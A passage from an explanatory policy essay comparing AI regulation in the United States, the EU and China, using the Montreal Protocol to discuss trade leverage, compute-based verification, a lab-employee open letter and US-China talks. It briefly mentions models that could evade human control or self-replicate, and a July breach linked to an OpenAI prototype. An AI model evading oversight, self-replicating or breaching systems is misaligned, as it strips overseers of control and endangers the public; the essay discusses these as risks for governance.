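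The administration has not applied its objection consistently. On 12 June it used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as CSIS notes. Anthropic suspended both for several weeks, and officials then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. These decisions held back American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on. A statute could also hold American companies back, but they would know the rules in advance.

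Sacks doesn't oppose voluntary caution. He told companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down without asking permission. A federal rule would at least keep a company that took this advice from losing ground to its American rivals.

### Would developers leave?

Even if China never caught up, strict rules could push American developers to work abroad. Whether that would make the world less safe depends on how many left and how careless they became. The table shows how much development could leave before total risk rose above its original level, assuming the rules reduce risk only for the work that stays.

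| Danger of the work abroad, compared with the same work at home before the rule | Share that could leave if the rule halves risk at home | Share that could leave if the rule cuts risk at home by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| **The same** | All of it | All of it |
| **Twice as great** | 33% | 9% |
| **Five times as great** | 11% | 2% |

A rule that is expensive and does little for safety could easily backfire by driving developers to countries without it. Disclosure rules are unlikely to have this effect because they cost too little to make moving worthwhile.

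A developer would also find it hard to avoid federal law by moving abroad. A company that trained its models in the Gulf would still want American customers, and Congress can impose the same duties on any model offered to them. It would also need advanced chips, whose export the United States controls. Duties tied to American customers would not cover a prototype that has none, like the one behind the July breach. Congress could close much of that gap by applying the law to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, but the law would not apply to a company founded abroad until it sold something in the United States.

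### The European Union's rules

A developer that moved to Europe to avoid American regulation would find stricter rules there, and most leading American companies already have to obey them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

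A voluntary code of practice gives these developers one way to show that they comply, and those that don't sign it must find another. Under the code, a developer sorts risks into tiers based on what models can do. Zhang and colleagues explain that at least one tier must lie beyond the developer's current models, and that the developer estimates when its models will reach that tier so that officials can prepare. None of the three American state laws requires such a forecast.

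The Act also covers companies based outside Europe if they supply the European market or if organisations in the EU use their systems' output, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The EU has delayed only part of the AI Act. In July 2026 it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, until December 2027 or later. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for a year. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that these duties stayed on schedule, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million. A company with $50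 billion in turnover could owe $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest fine in the American state frontier laws.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and outside evaluation, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office has ample legal power, but its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July breach from a company's blog post.

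Frazier's complaint about California's rules applies even more strongly to the EU's, because Ohioans can vote for members of Congress, which could overrule California, but they have no vote in the EU. If Congress passes nothing, the EU will continue to set the most demanding rules on American developers.

### China's rules

China checks AI services before their release, which no American law requires. Zhang and colleagues report that since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI capable of influencing public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. To pass, they must show that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably transparent and reliable. The assessment constrains release, but it was not designed to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon or evade human control.

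China's guidance on those dangers is mostly voluntary. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control but is not binding. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt development. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not disclosed the results. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want regulators to require both safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risk.

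| | European Union | China | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government check before release** | Officials may test a model, but developers don't need approval | Required for many public services | None |
| **Binding duties on catastrophic risk** | Yes | Few | Yes, mainly to write, publish and follow a safety framework |
| **Foreign developers** | Covered if they supply the EU | Covered if they serve the Chinese public | Covered if they do business in the state |
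| **Models that are never released** | Less clear | Largely outside the release rules | Partly covered |

China does regulate AI, but its binding rules address different dangers. A Chinese laboratory could probably train a model as risky as OpenAI's July prototype and use it internally without breaking those rules.

An American law might influence what China does next. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that the two countries' AI rules are closely linked because each government responds to the other's actions. But China might not copy the law, since its leaders could see American restraint as a chance to catch up. A treaty would be meant to make copying the better choice.

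### How the Montreal Protocol made countries join

The 1987 Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar spillover. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Each country would benefit if the others stopped making CFCs, even if it kept making them itself, and there was no world government to force it to stop.

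Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop importing products containing CFCs. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose export markets, and the loss would grow as more countries joined.

Suppose there are ten equal countries, and giving up CFCs costs a country 3. Each country that does so brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.5. Treaty members refuse to trade with non-members, and every broken trading relationship costs each side 0.5.

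| Other countries already in the treaty | Gain from joining without trade restrictions | Gain from joining with them |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | −2.5 | −7 |
| **5** | −2.5 | −2 |
| **7** | −2.5 | 0 |
| **9** | −2.5 | 2 |

Without the restrictions, every country prefers to stay out, although each would gain 2 if all ten joined. With the restrictions, a country does better by joining once at least eight others have. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the real restrictions worked in much this way, turning a cooperation problem into a coordination problem.

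The restrictions make a small treaty less attractive, as the top rows show. To deal with this, the Protocol did not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. It also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

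Trade restrictions don't fully explain the success of the CFC agreement. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. American law also helped. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and by the mid-1980s its manufacturers feared that more national limits would put them at a disadvantage abroad, so they came to support an international agreement. A federal AI law could similarly give American developers a reason to lobby for a treaty. Currently, a company that fears losing to China has more reason to lobby against any law.

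### What the AI equivalent would be

Nearly every country wants advanced AI chips, but few can make them. Countries with common frontier standards could agree to sell chips, rent out computing power and open their markets only to developers from countries that enforce the same standards. A small group could start such a scheme because American and allied companies dominate the supply of the best chips.

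The United States currently restricts China's access to advanced chips to keep it behind, regardless of China's safety rules. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November targets Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. A permanent ban might slow Chinese developers, but it would give China no reason to adopt safety standards, because doing so would not lift the ban. By contrast, a country that joined the Montreal Protocol could trade again.

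Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it pursues safety coordination with China. The controls could give American developers more time to be careful, but they also rule out the most valuable concession Washington could offer in return for Chinese restraint.

The offer might not be as valuable as American officials assume. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, to develop its own chip industry. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need. Threatening to cut off trade worked against small countries in the 1990s, but an AI treaty would depend on two very large ones.

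Trade restrictions would also miss some AI products. Anyone can copy open weights over the internet without going through customs. The Montreal Protocol had a similar gap, because its members decided it was impractical to ban goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as some electronics. Inspectors would similarly struggle to tell whether a foreign company had used an unsafe model to design a drug or write software.

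A federal law would make American offers more credible. At present, the president can promise China little more than that American companies will follow the voluntary September accord. If Congress gave an agency the power to limit dangerous training, the president could offer to use it in return for equivalent limits in China.

### How anyone could check

Cheating on a CFC ban shows up in atmospheric measurements, an advantage that AI standards lack. In 2018 scientists without access to any factory reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

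The closest AI equivalent is the electricity that training uses. Suppose an AI chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and runs for 90 days.

| Size of training run | Chips needed | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| **10^26 operations** | 13,000 | 18 megawatts |
| **10^27 operations** | 130,000 | 180 megawatts |
| **10^28 operations** | 1.3 million | 1,800 megawatts |

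Foreign governments would almost certainly notice the largest of these sites, which would use as much power as a big city. But a training run at the 10^26-operation threshold in American laws would fit in an ordinary data centre. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, but on the same assumptions they would be enough for nearly 70 runs of that size at once.

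Even a visible data centre may be serving customers or training a dangerous model, and power use alone won't reliably show which. A treaty would need inspectors or tamper-resistant records of what the chips were doing. Some groundwork exists, since Nvidia now requires certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to admit evaluators, which could show whether outsiders can monitor a laboratory without taking its secrets.

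Letting a rival country's inspectors in is much harder. Trump said in September that he would rather not open up American AI to China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up". The leading country has more secrets to lose from inspection, and a country that is behind has more reason to fear that an agreement would keep it behind. An agreement could start with checks that reveal little, such as counting chips and locating large data centres, and leave the contents of models for later.

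### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

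The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option to do so later. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that "each company—and country" was under pressure not to slow down alone. They were describing a collective-action problem among countries as well as companies, and a federal law would address only the one among companies.

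The letter is good evidence that people inside rival companies believe competition limits their choices. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it was not purely a protest by staff. The letter's main weakness is that the signatories didn't say who would decide when to slow down, what limit would apply or how anyone would verify it.

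### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, took a first step at their Washington summit in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The next round was set for November, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning against illusions about their differences.

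The incident channel is still mostly a promise. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). American officials can warn China only about incidents they know of, and no federal law requires developers to report them. The FRONTIER Act's reporting requirement would make the channel more useful even if China passed no matching law.

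The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither statement came with a way to check it. The meeting took place three days after the new American chip rule, to which China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected.

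On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still listed the next round of the US-China AI dialogue as due that month. It proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Chinese developers already have to pass an assessment, but it largely ignores catastrophic risks. American officials have tested models for those risks only under voluntary agreements with companies. If Congress made such tests compulsory, American negotiators could ask China to add them to its assessment.
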